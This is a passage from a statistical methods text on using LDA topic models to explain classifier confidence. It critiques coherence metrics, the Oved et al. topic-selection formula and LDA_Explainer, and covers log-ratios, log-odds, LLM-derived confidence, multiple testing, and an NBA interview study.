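| Some of the top words | NPMI | Average rating, out of 3 | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The top row comes from company earnings reports, where the same abbreviations appear side by side. This raises its NPMI score, but most readers find the words obscure. Words such as "mayor" and "governor" are related but may not occur within ten words of each other. The human tests also have faults. The property-listings topic makes sense to someone who knows the newspaper, yet only 23% found its intruder.

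Coherence scores and human judgements can disagree even when the readers know the subject. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and collected nearly 4,000 judgements from ten philosophy students. Top2Vec, which clusters embeddings, had the highest coherence, between 0.72 and 0.80, but the lowest word-intrusion accuracy (how often readers spot a word that was added to a topic and doesn't belong), at 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, 90%. LDA had the lowest coherence and ranked in the middle on accuracy. Intruders closer in meaning to the topic's words were somewhat harder to find, but correcting for this did not change the order of the models.

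Prouteau and colleagues also introduced a test of whether readers can tell a model's topics apart. A reader sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or from two similar ones. Readers agreed much less on this task than on word intrusion (a kappa of 0.27 against 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An analyst can check a suspicious topic in a similar way, by asking whether its top words seem to come from one theme or two.

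For collections that change over time, *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) found that the correlation between coherence and human judgement could be strongly positive, close to zero or negative, depending on the model and the collection. Applied researchers still use coherence, sometimes with suitable caution. *From Punishment to Protection* (2026), a study of US juvenile justice, fitted 182 topics to court opinions, and only 55 reached its usual threshold for good coherence. It used the scores as a guide instead of a cutoff because courts reuse so much statutory language. This approach also suits classifier studies, where researchers still need to read the topics that score well.

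### Judging documents as well as words

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test closer to how people use topics. A participant reads seven documents and 15 top words for a topic and writes a label. The participant then rates how well each of seven other documents fits the label, from 1 to 5, and ranks those documents by fit. Their topic proportions (θ) range from high to low, so the researchers can check whether people's judgements follow θ.

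They tested eight topics from each of three models on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of bills in the US Congress. For LDA, agreement between participants' ratings was 0.71 on Wikipedia but only 0.31 on the bills (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was 0.80 for groups built from Wikipedia's own categories, so the task was clear enough. Topics with low agreement tended to be too broad or to mix several themes. LDA's proportions matched people's judgements better than those of the two newer models did, which is another reason to start with LDA. NPMI did not help predict which topics would do well, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.01.

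Reading the documents also showed that LDA sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic only because no better topic was available. Word lists could not have revealed this problem. In the restaurant example, reviews about a broken lift might end up under "service" because the model has no topic for buildings.

### Language models as raters

The same study gave the tasks to language models. On individual documents, the larger models did about as well as a randomly chosen participant, while one small model was usually worse. The models were worse at ranking topics from best to worst, and nearly all their correlations with the human ranking were below 0.5. Individual participants' rankings agreed no better with the average of the other participants, so it is better to use more than one rater, whether human or model. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do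 better.

*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) reports stronger agreement between a language model's scores and human scores, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.95. But that study compared whole topic models and combined scores over many documents, so errors on individual topics could cancel out. They can't cancel out when an analyst is checking a single topic, such as whether topic 14 is about service.

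The results also depend on which test is used. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compared two common ways of using a language model as a judge, rating coherence and finding intruders, and their results correlated at only 0.51 to 0.68. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), GPT-4.1 was given five sentences and had to find the one that came from a different group. It succeeded 94.6% of the time with the easiest way of choosing the sentences and 72.4% with the hardest, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the intruders were chosen.

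Language models can also miss the disagreement among people that reveals a bad topic, and running the same model several times does not replace asking several people. Hingmire and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to rate how related each topic's words were. It gave the "freedom" topic the top score, 3 out of 3, although people's assessments of that topic were the least consistent of the 15 topics. Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge in *ProxAnn* that their method replaces one person, while disagreement among several people is often the best sign of a poor topic.

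*Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026), which studies company reviews, also scores topics on whether their texts take a consistent stance. This newer check suits the topic method particularly well. A "service" topic that mixes praise with criticism would score badly, and the analyst would then know not to read much into a weak correlation with p̂. Language-model and human ratings agreed closely on stance consistency and on how well a label fits its topic. For now, a language model is a useful extra rater, especially when there are hundreds of topics, but people should read any topic that will appear in a conclusion.

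### Readable topics need not be predictive topics

Rijcken, Kaymak and colleagues (2022), in *Topic Modeling for Interpretable Text Classification From EHRs*, looked for a relationship between how readable topics are and how much information they carry about the outcome. They combined Dutch psychiatric notes into 4,280 documents, one for each stay in a department, of which 425 concerned patients who became violent. They fitted 17 topic models with different numbers of topics and ten runs for each setting, 3,210 fits in all, and trained a logistic regression to predict violence from each set of topics.

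Their interpretability score was coherence multiplied by diversity, which is the share of distinct words among all the topics' top words. For example, a set of topics with a coherence of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.5 scores 0.30, while a set with 0.45 and 0.95 scores 0.43. They found no correlation between this score and predictive performance across the models. Within single models, the relationship was sometimes positive and sometimes slightly negative.

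No person rated the topics, and coherence is only weakly linked to human judgement, so the study cannot show that topics people find readable predict no better than others. It also covers only one private dataset, and its classifiers took topics as input, whereas the topic method is used to describe a classifier that reads the text itself. The result is still a reason to keep unreadable topics in the analyst's table, because they may carry much of the information. A column labelled "unclear" that has a strong correlation is worth reporting under that label. Rijcken and colleagues also found that LDA predicted better with the whole topic distribution than with only the top 20 words, so the words that readers never see can matter.

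### A protocol for naming topics

These findings suggest a procedure of four steps, which a small team can carry out in a few days.

**The analyst should read documents along with the top words.** For each topic, the analyst prepares a sheet with about 20 top words, their combined probability, and perhaps 15 reviews, most with high proportions of the topic and some with moderate ones. Reading the reviews helps the analyst avoid a plausible but wrong interpretation based on a few striking words. The moderate cases matter because few reviews are almost entirely about one theme. The sheet should also give each review's branch, date and length. If 12 of the 15 reviews come from Leeds, but only a tenth of the collection does, the topic may describe Leeds more than its apparent subject. *Topic models do not model topics*, a critique of the method, notes that text length, complexity and genre complicate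 estimates of how much of a topic a document contains.

**Two people should name the topics independently.** In a joint discussion, one would probably adopt the other's first guess. Each person writes a name, a sentence on what belongs under it, and the reason for choosing it, and may answer "mixed" or "unclear". Giving them the topic's words in different orders reduces the influence of the first word. Different names, such as "slow staff" and "waiting times", may mean the same thing, so it is better to compare how the two people apply their own definitions to new reviews. Suppose each marks 20 of 40 reviews as fitting, and they agree on 34. Their agreement is 0.85, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A kappa near zero would mean that the two names describe different things or that the topic has no clear theme.

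**Naming topics before seeing the classifier's results.** The people who name the topics should not see p̂, predicted classes or correlations, and the analyst should save a dated list of names before calculating any of these. This keeps hindsight from influencing the names. For example, a topic with "table", "wait", "night" and "full" could be "slow service" or "busy evenings". "Slow service" would seem obvious to an analyst who knew that the topic went with predicted complaints, and "busy evenings" would seem just as obvious if it went with predicted praise. A fixed list also stops the analyst from quietly dropping a topic whose correlation is inconvenient. If later reading shows that a name was wrong, the analyst can change it but should report both versions.

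**A blinded rater can match topics to tasks.** This check needs several classifiers. Suppose the chain has four, which predict complaints, repeat visits, large parties and food-safety reports, and the analyst has found the topic most strongly associated with each. A new rater sees the four topic sheets in random order and tries to match them to the tasks. The rater isn't shown the correct pairs because people can explain almost any pairing after they have seen it. A rater who guesses has a 1/24 chance, about 4%, of getting all four right, but a 29% chance of getting at least two right, so two correct matches are weak evidence. Asking ten raters helps average out individual mistakes, but the test still covers only four topics.

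A correlation can be real even if raters fail to match the topic to the prediction. Raters would not guess, for example, that predicted complaints correlate with a topic about parking, but that correlation may be the most important finding in the study. The analyst has to support such a correlation with further evidence instead of relying on how natural the pairing sounds.

Hingmire and colleagues propose reporting topics with a "Topic Card" that records who named a topic, their background and reasons, any prompts given to a language model, and how much the results depend on the name. The last item is the most useful here because if "slow service" and "busy evenings" would lead the restaurant chain to different decisions, readers need to know that both names were possible.

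### When a rough topic is enough

Some uses of topics need less care. Chang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that topics are useful for exploring collections and finding documents, because people could see the common theme in many topics and often linked documents to the same topics as the model did. An analyst with 50,000 reviews and no idea what affects a classifier can sort the reviews by their share of topic 14, read the top 20, and learn something, even if topic 14 has only a provisional name or mixes two themes. If the reviews suggest that the classifier responds to complaints about parking, the analyst can test that idea directly without relying on the topic's name.

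But researchers can use this defence to excuse almost anything. *Topic models do not model topics* criticises the common practice of calling results "exploratory" and then never connecting them to a wider argument. A rough topic is good enough for deciding which reviews to read next, but if the chain plans to retrain its waiters because "service" goes with predicted complaints, it should first check that the topic is about service.

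## Measuring the link between topics and confidence

After naming the topics, the analyst can examine the table of topic proportions and confidences. Oved and colleagues summarized such a table in three ways. They selected one topic for each predicted class, plotted average confidence against the proportion of the topic selected for the positive class, and drew a heat map of the correlation between each topic's proportion and confidence. All three summaries take minutes to compute, but the formula for selecting topics can pick the wrong one when the classifier predicts one class much more often than the other.

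### The original selection formula

The formula first reduces each prediction to a sign. A document has ŷ = +1 if p̂ is at least 0.5, and ŷ = −1 otherwise. For each topic z, the analyst then adds up the topic's share in every test document, with that sign:

S(z) = Σᵢ ŷᵢ · θᵢ(z)

The positive class topic is the one with the largest sum, and the negative class topic is the one with the smallest. Oved and colleagues describe the positive class topic in words as the one with "the largest probability difference between positive and negative model predictions". The sum matches that difference only if the classifier predicts both classes equally often.

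Ten restaurant reviews are enough to show the problem. The complaint classifier labels eight of them "complaint", the positive class, and the topic model has three topics.

| Topic | Mean share in the 8 positive predictions | Mean share in the 2 negative predictions | Sum S | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 4.0 − 1.2 = 2.8 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5 | +0.15 |
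| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 2.4 − 0.7 = 1.7 | −0.05 |

According to the formula, A is the positive class topic and B the negative one. This is backwards, because B is the only topic that is more common among the positive predictions. A gets the largest sum because it makes up about half of every review, and four in five reviews have a plus sign.

A little algebra separates the two things that S measures. With n documents, of which n₊ have positive and n₋ negative predictions,

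S(z) = (n₊ − n₋) · (overall mean share of z) + (2n₊n₋/n) · (difference of means for z)

The two terms are 3.12 and −0.32 for A, and 1.02 and 0.48 for B. The first term depends only on how common the topic is and how lopsided the predictions are, and here it outweighs the second. When n₊ equals n₋, the first term is zero and the formula selects the same topics as the difference of means. The difference of means is just as easy to compute and works whether or not n₊ equals n₋, so there is no good reason to use the original sum.

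The difference of means can miss rare topics, because a topic with an average share of 0.02 can hardly show a difference of 0.15, however closely it follows the predictions. Both rules also treat a prediction with p̂ = 0.51 the same as one with p̂ = 0.99. Correlating topic shares with p̂ avoids both problems.

### LDA_Explainer

Rosenman and colleagues implement the method in a single Python class, LDA_Explainer. It selects one "separating" topic, the one with the largest absolute value of S, instead of a positive and a negative topic, and keeps the sign of the score. According to *LDA Explanation*, this makes the rule symmetric between the two classes. But the rule does not correct for unequal numbers of predictions, and in the ten-review example the software would select A with a score of +2.8.

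The result can be even odder when positive predictions are rare, as they usually are for complaints. With the same mean shares but only two positive predictions and eight negative ones, the scores are −3.8 for A, 0.0 for B and −2.2 for C. Topic B comes last even though it is four times as common in predicted complaints as in the other reviews.

The software accepts only two-class predictions. It requires the classifier's confidences but uses them only for the curve described below. The score depends only on the predicted classes. The analyst can optionally assign each text to a domain, such as dine-in or delivery reviews, and the software then selects a separating topic for each domain as well as for the whole collection. This helps because a theme may be associated with complaints in one domain but not in another. However, a topic that describes the domain itself will have a high share in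 nearly all of the domain's texts. If the classifier flags most delivery reviews, the software will probably select a general "delivery" topic as the separating topic for delivery, whether or not it distinguishes flagged delivery reviews from the rest.

The software fits LDA to the texts it explains, and its documented interface has no option for supplying topics learned elsewhere. An analyst who wants to fit topics on one set of texts and score them on another therefore has to fit LDA with another tool. Analysts who use the same texts for both steps can still avoid the scoring problem by calculating differences of means or correlations from the full matrix of topic proportions, which is stored in the fitted object.

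### The binned curve

After selecting a topic, Oved and colleagues sorted the test documents into ten bins by the topic's share and averaged the confidences in each:

f(j) = mean of p̂ over documents with j − 0.1 < θ ≤ j, for j = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1

A rising curve means that documents with more of the topic have higher confidence on average.

Equal-width bins work poorly for topic proportions because most documents contain very little of any given topic. In a model with 15 topics and a prior α of 0.34 for each, the average that Jiang estimated for economics abstracts, about 775 of 1,000 generated documents have a share of 0.1 or less for a given topic, and only about seven have a share above 0.5. The right half of the curve is then based on seven documents spread over five bins. If p̂ has a standard deviation of 0.3 within a bin, the 95% interval for the bin's average is about ±0.03 with 400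 documents and ±0.48 with four. Analysts should therefore print the number of documents under each point.

Economists call this kind of graph a binned scatter plot. *On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2019) works out its statistical properties. Economists usually give every bin the same number of observations (here, documents), which prevents nearly empty bins. The usual choice of 10 or 20 bins has no general justification. Too few bins can hide a bend in the curve, and too many make it jagged. The paper shows that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many documents need only twice as many bins. The accompanying software estimates this number from the data.

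Very different datasets can produce the same plot because it shows only averages. For example, if praise and criticism of the staff cancel out, the curve for "service" is flat, but plotting the individual reviews would show the two groups.

A statement about the curve's shape, such as "confidence rises throughout", is about all the averages together, so separate intervals around each point are not enough to support it. Cattaneo and colleagues provide confidence bands for the whole curve and a formal test of whether it always rises. They also warn that a common way of adjusting for other variables can distort the curve. To adjust for review length, for example, an analyst might remove its linear effect from both θ and p̂ and then bin the residuals. Putting the bins and the length into one regression avoids this problem.

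None of these corrections helps if the analyst chose the topic because it correlates with the predictions and then draws the curve from the same documents. With 200 reviews and 30 topics unrelated to the classifier, the highest of the 30 correlations with p̂ will still average about 0.14, so the curve for that topic will tend to rise. The analyst can avoid this by selecting the topic on one half of the documents and plotting the curve on the other half.

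### The heat map and the sum-to-one constraint

The heat map shows the correlation between each topic's share and p̂, with one row or column per topic. If there are several classifiers, each has its own set of cells. The heat map is the most informative of the three original summaries because it covers every topic rather than just one, and a prediction may well be associated with several.

Its cells are not independent, however. A document's topic proportions sum to one, which is a constant, and a constant has no covariance with anything. The covariances between the topics and p̂ therefore have to sum to zero:

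Σ_z Cov(θ(z), p̂) = Cov(Σ_z θ(z), p̂) = Cov(1, p̂) = 0

The differences of means in the ten-review example also sum to zero (−0.10 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0). Correlations need not sum to zero, because each is a covariance divided by a different standard deviation, but they cannot all be positive or all negative.

A link with one topic therefore creates opposite links with others. For example, a classifier's confidence p̂ might be exactly 0.2 + 0.6 · (service share), in a collection where the rest of every review is two parts food to one part price. If the service share has a variance of 0.04, its covariance with p̂ is 0.024, while the covariances for food and price are −0.016 and −0.008. The correlations are +1 for service and −1 for both food and price. An analyst who looked only at the food column would conclude that talk about food lowers the chance of a predicted complaint, when it only takes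 up space that would otherwise go to service.

Rank correlations, such as Spearman's, are a reasonable choice for the heat map because topic proportions are so skewed. But because of LDA's prior, a review with no words from a topic still gets a share of α/(N + Kα), which depends only on the review's length. With 30 topics and α = 0.1, this share is 0.0077 for a 10-word review and 0.0010 for a 100-word review. Reviews that don't mention the staff are therefore ranked on "service" by length, shortest first. If the classifier tends to be more confident about long complaints, this can lower the correlation for every rare topic. Treating all reviews with no words from the topic as tied removes this artefact.

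### Log-ratios

Statisticians have a standard treatment for data that sum to a constant, which they call compositional data. It replaces shares with logarithms of their ratios. The additive log-ratio compares each topic with a chosen reference topic, and the centred log-ratio compares it with the geometric mean of all the topics:

additive: log(θₖ / θ_ref)  centred: log θₖ − (1/K) · Σⱼ log θⱼ

For a review with shares of 0.5 for food, 0.3 for service and 0.2 for price, the additive log-ratios with price as the reference are 0.92 for food and 0.41 for service. The centred log-ratios are 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44. Ratios are useful mainly because they do not depend on which other parts the analyst includes. If the review gained a long paragraph about parking, the shares of food and service would both fall, but the ratio between them would still be 5 to 3.

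Researchers disagree about whether the treatment is necessary. *Interpretation of Compositional Regression with Application to Time Budget Analysis* (2016) compares a regression on raw percentages of people's time with one on log-ratios, and argues that the constant sum drives the raw-percentage results. Its claim that including every part would have raised the regression's R² to 1 holds only if the outcome is an exact linear function of the parts, which p̂ is not.

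Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, defend using the original scale for complete compositions, whose parts cover the whole. In their main example, 980 people's activities fill a 24-hour day. An extra hour of work has to come from another activity, so the negative correlation between work and leisure (−0.59) describes a real trade-off. They would use ratios to analyse a partial list, such as five of the many chemicals in a rock.

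Topic proportions are complete in this sense because LDA assigns every remaining word to a topic. Dropping the topics labelled "unclear" and rescaling the rest to sum to one makes the proportions incomplete, which is another reason to keep those topics.

Log-ratios also require a way to handle zeros, which have no logarithm. Almost half of Greenacre and Erb's activity records were zeros, and they had to replace each one with five minutes. LDA shares are never zero, but an absent topic's share comes entirely from the prior. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the logarithm of such a share by roughly 2.3, while a real increase in the service share from 0.3 to 0.6 raises its logarithm by only 0.7. In short reviews with many topics, log-ratios can therefore reflect the settings of LDA more than the text.

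Log-ratios don't remove the constraint either. Centred log-ratios sum to zero in every document, so their covariances with p̂ also sum to zero, and additive log-ratios depend on which topic is used as the reference. In Greenacre and Erb's two examples, log-ratios fit better when predicting people's health from their activities, but raw shares fit better when predicting a fish's habitat from its stomach contents. For topics, it makes sense to use raw shares in the main analysis and check whether log-ratios change the conclusion.

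### Log-odds instead of saturated probabilities

The confidence column may also need a transformation. Many neural classifiers give most documents a p̂ very close to 0 or 1, where even large changes in the evidence barely move it. If one more harsh remark about a waiter adds 0.5 to the score that goes into the sigmoid, p̂ rises from 0.50 to 0.62 for a borderline review, but only from 0.990 to 0.994 for a review that is already near 1. If harsh remarks mostly appear in reviews full of other complaints, their correlation with p̂ will be weak even though each remark adds the same amount to the score.

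The usual remedy is to work with log-odds:

log-odds = log( p̂ / (1 − p̂) )

This reverses the sigmoid and recovers the score, so the harsh remark adds 0.5 in both reviews. Saving the score directly is better than computing it from p̂, because in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic any score above about 17 gives a p̂ of exactly 1, whose log-odds are infinite.

Log-odds have the opposite fault: they exaggerate differences that don't matter in practice. The step from 0.999 to 0.99999 is about as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.99, but the restaurant would treat reviews with the first two scores the same way. Rank correlations are the same for p̂ and log-odds, unless rounding has created ties in p̂. For averages, ordinary correlations and regressions, the analyst can report both scales, since a topic that matters only for p̂ is mainly shifting borderline cases, while one that matters only for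 log-odds is mainly shifting extreme ones.

### Confidence from a language model

Many classifiers are now general language models given an instruction such as "Is this review a complaint? Answer yes or no." Unlike a trained classifier, they do not produce a single p̂, so the analyst has to construct one. The main options are to read the probabilities of the possible answers, prompt the model for a confidence rating, or run it several times and count the answers.

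*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares these options for 11 open-weight models on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels each. It measures AUROC, here the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than an incorrect one, where guessing scores 0.5. Scores based on token probabilities averaged 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and repeated sampling. Stated confidence on a five-step verbal scale was the best calibrated, but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

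Stated confidence is particularly hard to use with the topic method because it takes so few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on a whole sentiment dataset and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. The method cannot link topics to differences in confidence between documents that received the same value. Repeated sampling is also coarse. Cook and Song drew ten answers per document, so their confidence estimates could only vary in steps of 0.1.

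The evidence on whether token probabilities are better than stated confidence is mixed. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, the same Qwen model's stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than its token probabilities (0.66 against 0.62). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which of the two looks better can depend on the method of measurement, even for identical answers. AUROC matters less for the topic method, though, because it measures how well confidence tracks correctness, while the analyst wants a fine-grained record of which way the classifier leans. Token probabilities provide that record most directly.

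For a yes-or-no question, the analyst can divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" 0.60, "no" 0.15 and everything else 0.25, then p̂ is 0.80. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) notes that when a model writes its label freely, the probability of the generated text is a noisy proxy for confidence in the label, especially if labels are long or varied. Cook and Song instead allowed only valid labels at each step. They also tried replacing labels with single letters, which preserved AUROC but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. Changing the answer format can therefore change the classifier, so the analyst should collect confidences with the format the classifier uses in practice.

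Merdjanovska and colleagues refine a model's stated confidence by averaging over the digits it might have written, weighted by each digit's probability. This requires token probabilities, which some commercial services do not return. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the refined confidence is 87 + 4 = 91%. Across four datasets, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from at most 12 to at least 630. Stated confidence usually refers to the label the model chose, so 91% for "not a complaint" becomes a p̂ of 0.09.

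Cook and Song tested the models without letting them reason first. When a model writes out its reasoning, that text has usually determined the answer before the model outputs the label, so the label's probability is likely to be close to 1 even if earlier reasoning pointed to a different label. Running such a model many times and counting how often it gives each label takes a lot of compute, but probably gives a better p̂.

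### Many tests and grouped documents

The heat map in the basketball study covers 36 topics and seven prediction tasks, so it has 252 cells for each classifier. Even if no topic were linked to confidence, about 13 of those cells would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among reported results. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with a limit of 0.05 · k/m, and accepts every result up to the last one within its limit. For five topics with p-values of 0.004, 0.022, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.300, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last within its limit, so the first three topics count as findings, even though the second is above its own limit. Testing each topic at 5% would have accepted four, while the stricter Bonferroni correction, which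 compares every p-value with 0.05/5, would have accepted one. Greenacre and Erb applied the procedure to 98 tests in their study of daily activities and obtained a cut-off of p = 0.02.

The p-values for the correlations between topic proportions and confidence came from permutation tests, which suit skewed topic proportions. The analyst shuffles the confidence scores (p̂) among the documents and recalculates the correlations, repeating this 9,999 times to show how large a correlation arises by chance. Recording the largest absolute correlation across all topics in each shuffle gives a single cut-off for the whole heat map. This cut-off also allows for the links between topics that arise because their proportions sum to one.

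Simple shuffling assumes that the documents are independent, and often they are not. The 1,337 interviews in the basketball study came from only 36 players, and a restaurant chain's reviews come from a limited number of branches. Suppose the chain has 20 branches with 50 reviews each, and differences between branches account for 30% of the variance in the service share and 20% of the variance in confidence. The variance of the estimated association is then larger by a factor of about

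1 + (50 − 1) · 0.3 · 0.2 = 3.94

This nearly doubles the standard error. The 1,000 reviews are worth about 250 independent ones.

To get honest intervals, the analyst can resample whole branches instead of single reviews, and recalculate the correlation each time. A second check is to shuffle confidences only within each branch. If "service" goes with p̂ across the chain but not within any branch, the association comes from differences between branches. Perhaps Leeds has both slow service and a broken heating system, and the classifier responds to the heating. (An association can also arise simply because the classifier is often right about which reviews are complaints, which calls for a control for the true label.)

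### Regressing confidence on all the topics

Separate correlations can't show whether food lowers confidence or merely leaves less room for service. A regression on all the topics can, as long as the mix of the other topics varies between reviews:

log-odds of p̂ = β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + β_Kθ_K + error

The equation has no separate intercept because the shares sum to one, so adding 1 to every coefficient has the same effect as adding 1 to an intercept. As Jiang explains, this means that only differences between coefficients are meaningful. If "service" has a coefficient of 1.5 and "food" and "price" both have −1.5, moving 10 percentage points of a review from food to service raises the predicted log-odds by 0.1 · 3 = 0.3, while moving them from food to price leaves it unchanged. In the heat map, food and price would both have appeared to indicate a satisfied customer.

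Greenacre and Erb include a constant and make the coefficients sum to zero. This gives the same predictions and is easier to interpret, because each coefficient then shows how a topic compares with the average topic. *Distributed Linear Regression with Compositional Covariates* (2023) describes the equivalent model for log-ratios, in which the coefficients on the logarithms of the shares also sum to zero.

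The errors in θ discussed earlier can bias these coefficients too. To avoid this, Jiang proposes estimating the coefficients directly from patterns of words and outcomes, without calculating any document's θ. In Jiang's simulations, the 95% intervals from this method contained the true coefficient 96% to 98% of the time. However, the method still treats words only as evidence about θ, which is wrong for a classifier because "awful" and "waiter" may belong to the same topic but have very different effects on p̂.

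The regression also provides the most useful single number in the analysis, the held-out R². The analyst fits the regression on some documents, predicts the log-odds for others, and calculates

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

If the log-odds have a variance of 4 in the held-out reviews and the average squared error is 3, then R² is 0.25, so the topics leave 75% of the variation in the classifier's output unexplained. Held-out documents are needed because a regression with many topics always fits its own data to some extent. If it were fitted to 200 reviews with 30 topics unrelated to the classifier, R² on those same reviews would average about 0.15, whereas the held-out R² would be around zero or negative. If the reviews are grouped by branch, whole branches should be held out.

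A correlation of 0.3 between the topic "service" and confidence may be real, but the topic accounts for only 9% of the variance in confidence. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, an analysis of essay-scoring models, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) made it a rule to check how well readable features reproduced a model's scores before interpreting any of them. With 61 features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation errors, their best method achieved a held-out R² between 0.81 and 0.95 for six models. These figures measure agreement with the scoring models, not with human graders. Topic shares will often explain much less of the variance in a classifier's confidence.

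Comparing the result with other regressions shows where the unexplained part comes from. If the regression on topics reaches 0.25 but one on word counts reaches 0.60, much of the loss comes from grouping words into topics, and a model with more topics might help. The remaining 0.40 may reflect word order, negation, punctuation or interactions between words, which no set of LDA topics can capture. If review length and branch alone reach 0.20, the topic result may have little to do with themes.

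A regression with a high R² can still miss something important. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that simple models could closely reproduce a neural network's outputs and still miss the network's gains in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases, the imitation predicted the real outcome less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. A topic regression with an R² of 0.95 could likewise be wrong about all five reviews that mention salmonella, which are the ones the restaurant chain most needs its classifier to catch.

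## The original study of basketball interviews

Oved and colleagues set out to predict how a basketball player would perform in his next game from interviews he gave beforehand. Nobody knows in advance which words in an interview should predict fouls, whereas a reader can usually point to the words that make a film review positive.

### The interviews and the seven tasks

The researchers collected 2,144 interviews with 36 leading players in the NBA, the main North American league, from 14 seasons ending in 2018. When a player gave two interviews between consecutive games, the researchers combined them, which left 1,337 texts. Almost all come from the playoffs, the knockout stage at the end of the season. The interviews average about 1,700 words, so their topic proportions should be much less noisy than those of a short restaurant review. For an underlying topic share of 0.3, the sampling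 error is about 0.01.

Each interview has seven labels, one for each measure of the player's next game. A label is positive if the player's value for that measure is at or above his own mean. LeBron James, for example, has a mean pass risk of 0.34. A game with seven assists (passes that lead to a score) and four turnovers (losses of the ball) has a pass risk of 4/11, or 0.36, so its label is positive, but one more assist would lower the pass risk to 0.33 and make the label negative. Comparing each player with himself lets one classifier learn from all 36 players, even though some shoot or pass far more than others.

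| Task | Measure for one game | Commonest class | LSTM | BERT-A-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouls | Personal fouls | 50.4% | 56.7% | 57.5% |
| Points | Points scored | 52.4% | 58.2% | 60.1% |
| Shooting success | Successful shots / all shots | 50.9% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| Pass risk | Turnovers / (assists + turnovers) | 52.8% | 58.2% | 58.6% |
| Shot risk | Three-point shots / all shots | 57.3% | 55.2% | 63.4% |
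| Two-point distance | Mean distance of two-point shots | 55.3% | 55.8% | 61.9% |
| Three-point distance | Mean distance of three-point shots | 58.9% | 58.2% | 60.8% |

The last three columns show accuracy. "Commonest class" is the accuracy of always predicting the more frequent label. For each task, Oved and colleagues set aside 20% of the interviews, about 267, as a test set with the same balance of labels as the whole collection. They also predicted performance in single quarters of a game, but models that used text performed best in only three of those seven tasks. The topic analysis covers whole games.

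BERT-A-T, the best of the classifiers that used only text, splits an interview into pairs of a question and its answer. A pretrained BERT model turns each pair into a list of 1,024 numbers. An attention layer gives each pair a weight and combines the lists into one, and a final layer converts the result into p̂. Oved and colleagues kept BERT's parameters fixed and trained only the attention layer and the final layer. BERT-A-T therefore learned from basketball only how to weight the pairs and how to use BERT's existing description of them. Average accuracy fell by 0.6 points when the researchers trained BERT further on the interviews before training the other layers.

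### Interpreting a weak classifier

On every task, BERT-A-T was more accurate than always predicting the most common class, by 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points. The 7.1-point gain for fouls means it classified about 19 more interviews correctly. An accuracy near 60% on 267 interviews has a standard error of about 3 points, so six of the gains are roughly two standard errors or a little more, but the gain for three-point distance could easily be due to chance. Oved and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1 point between training runs, which doesn't include variation from which interviews were in the test set.

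The classifier probably found information in the interviews that recent statistics do not contain, since models that used only the player's last three games did little better than always predicting the most common class. But the classifier gets about 40% of its predictions wrong, which makes it a poor guide to basketball, and a topic associated with its predictions may have almost no connection with what happens in the game.

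Suppose a topic has a correlation of 0.30 with predicted fouls. If the two classes are equally common, both in the predictions and in reality, an accuracy of 57.5% corresponds to a correlation of 2 · 0.575 − 1 = 0.15 between predicted and actual class. If the topic has no other link with fouls, its correlation with actual fouls is 0.30 · 0.15 = 0.045. A correlation that small needs about 1,900 interviews to be significant at the 5% level, more than the study had. Oved and colleagues were right to group the test interviews by predicted class instead of actual class, since they wanted to describe the classifier, but this choice makes their topics weak evidence about players.

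### The topics and their readings

The researchers fitted LDA to the training interviews and chose 36 topics by coherence. For each task, they then picked the positive class topic and interpreted its top ten words.

| Task | Some of the top words | Authors' reading | Does confidence rise with the topic's share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouls | aggressive, defensively, guard, turnover | Aggressive, defensive play | Yes |
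| Points | fun, star, great, enjoy, fan | Joyfulness | Yes |
| Shooting success | year, season, championship, career | Importance of the game, long-term thinking | Yes |
| Pass risk | try, physical, intensity, attack | Willingness to take risks | Yes |
| Shot risk | shot, miss, three, confident | Willingness to take risks | No |
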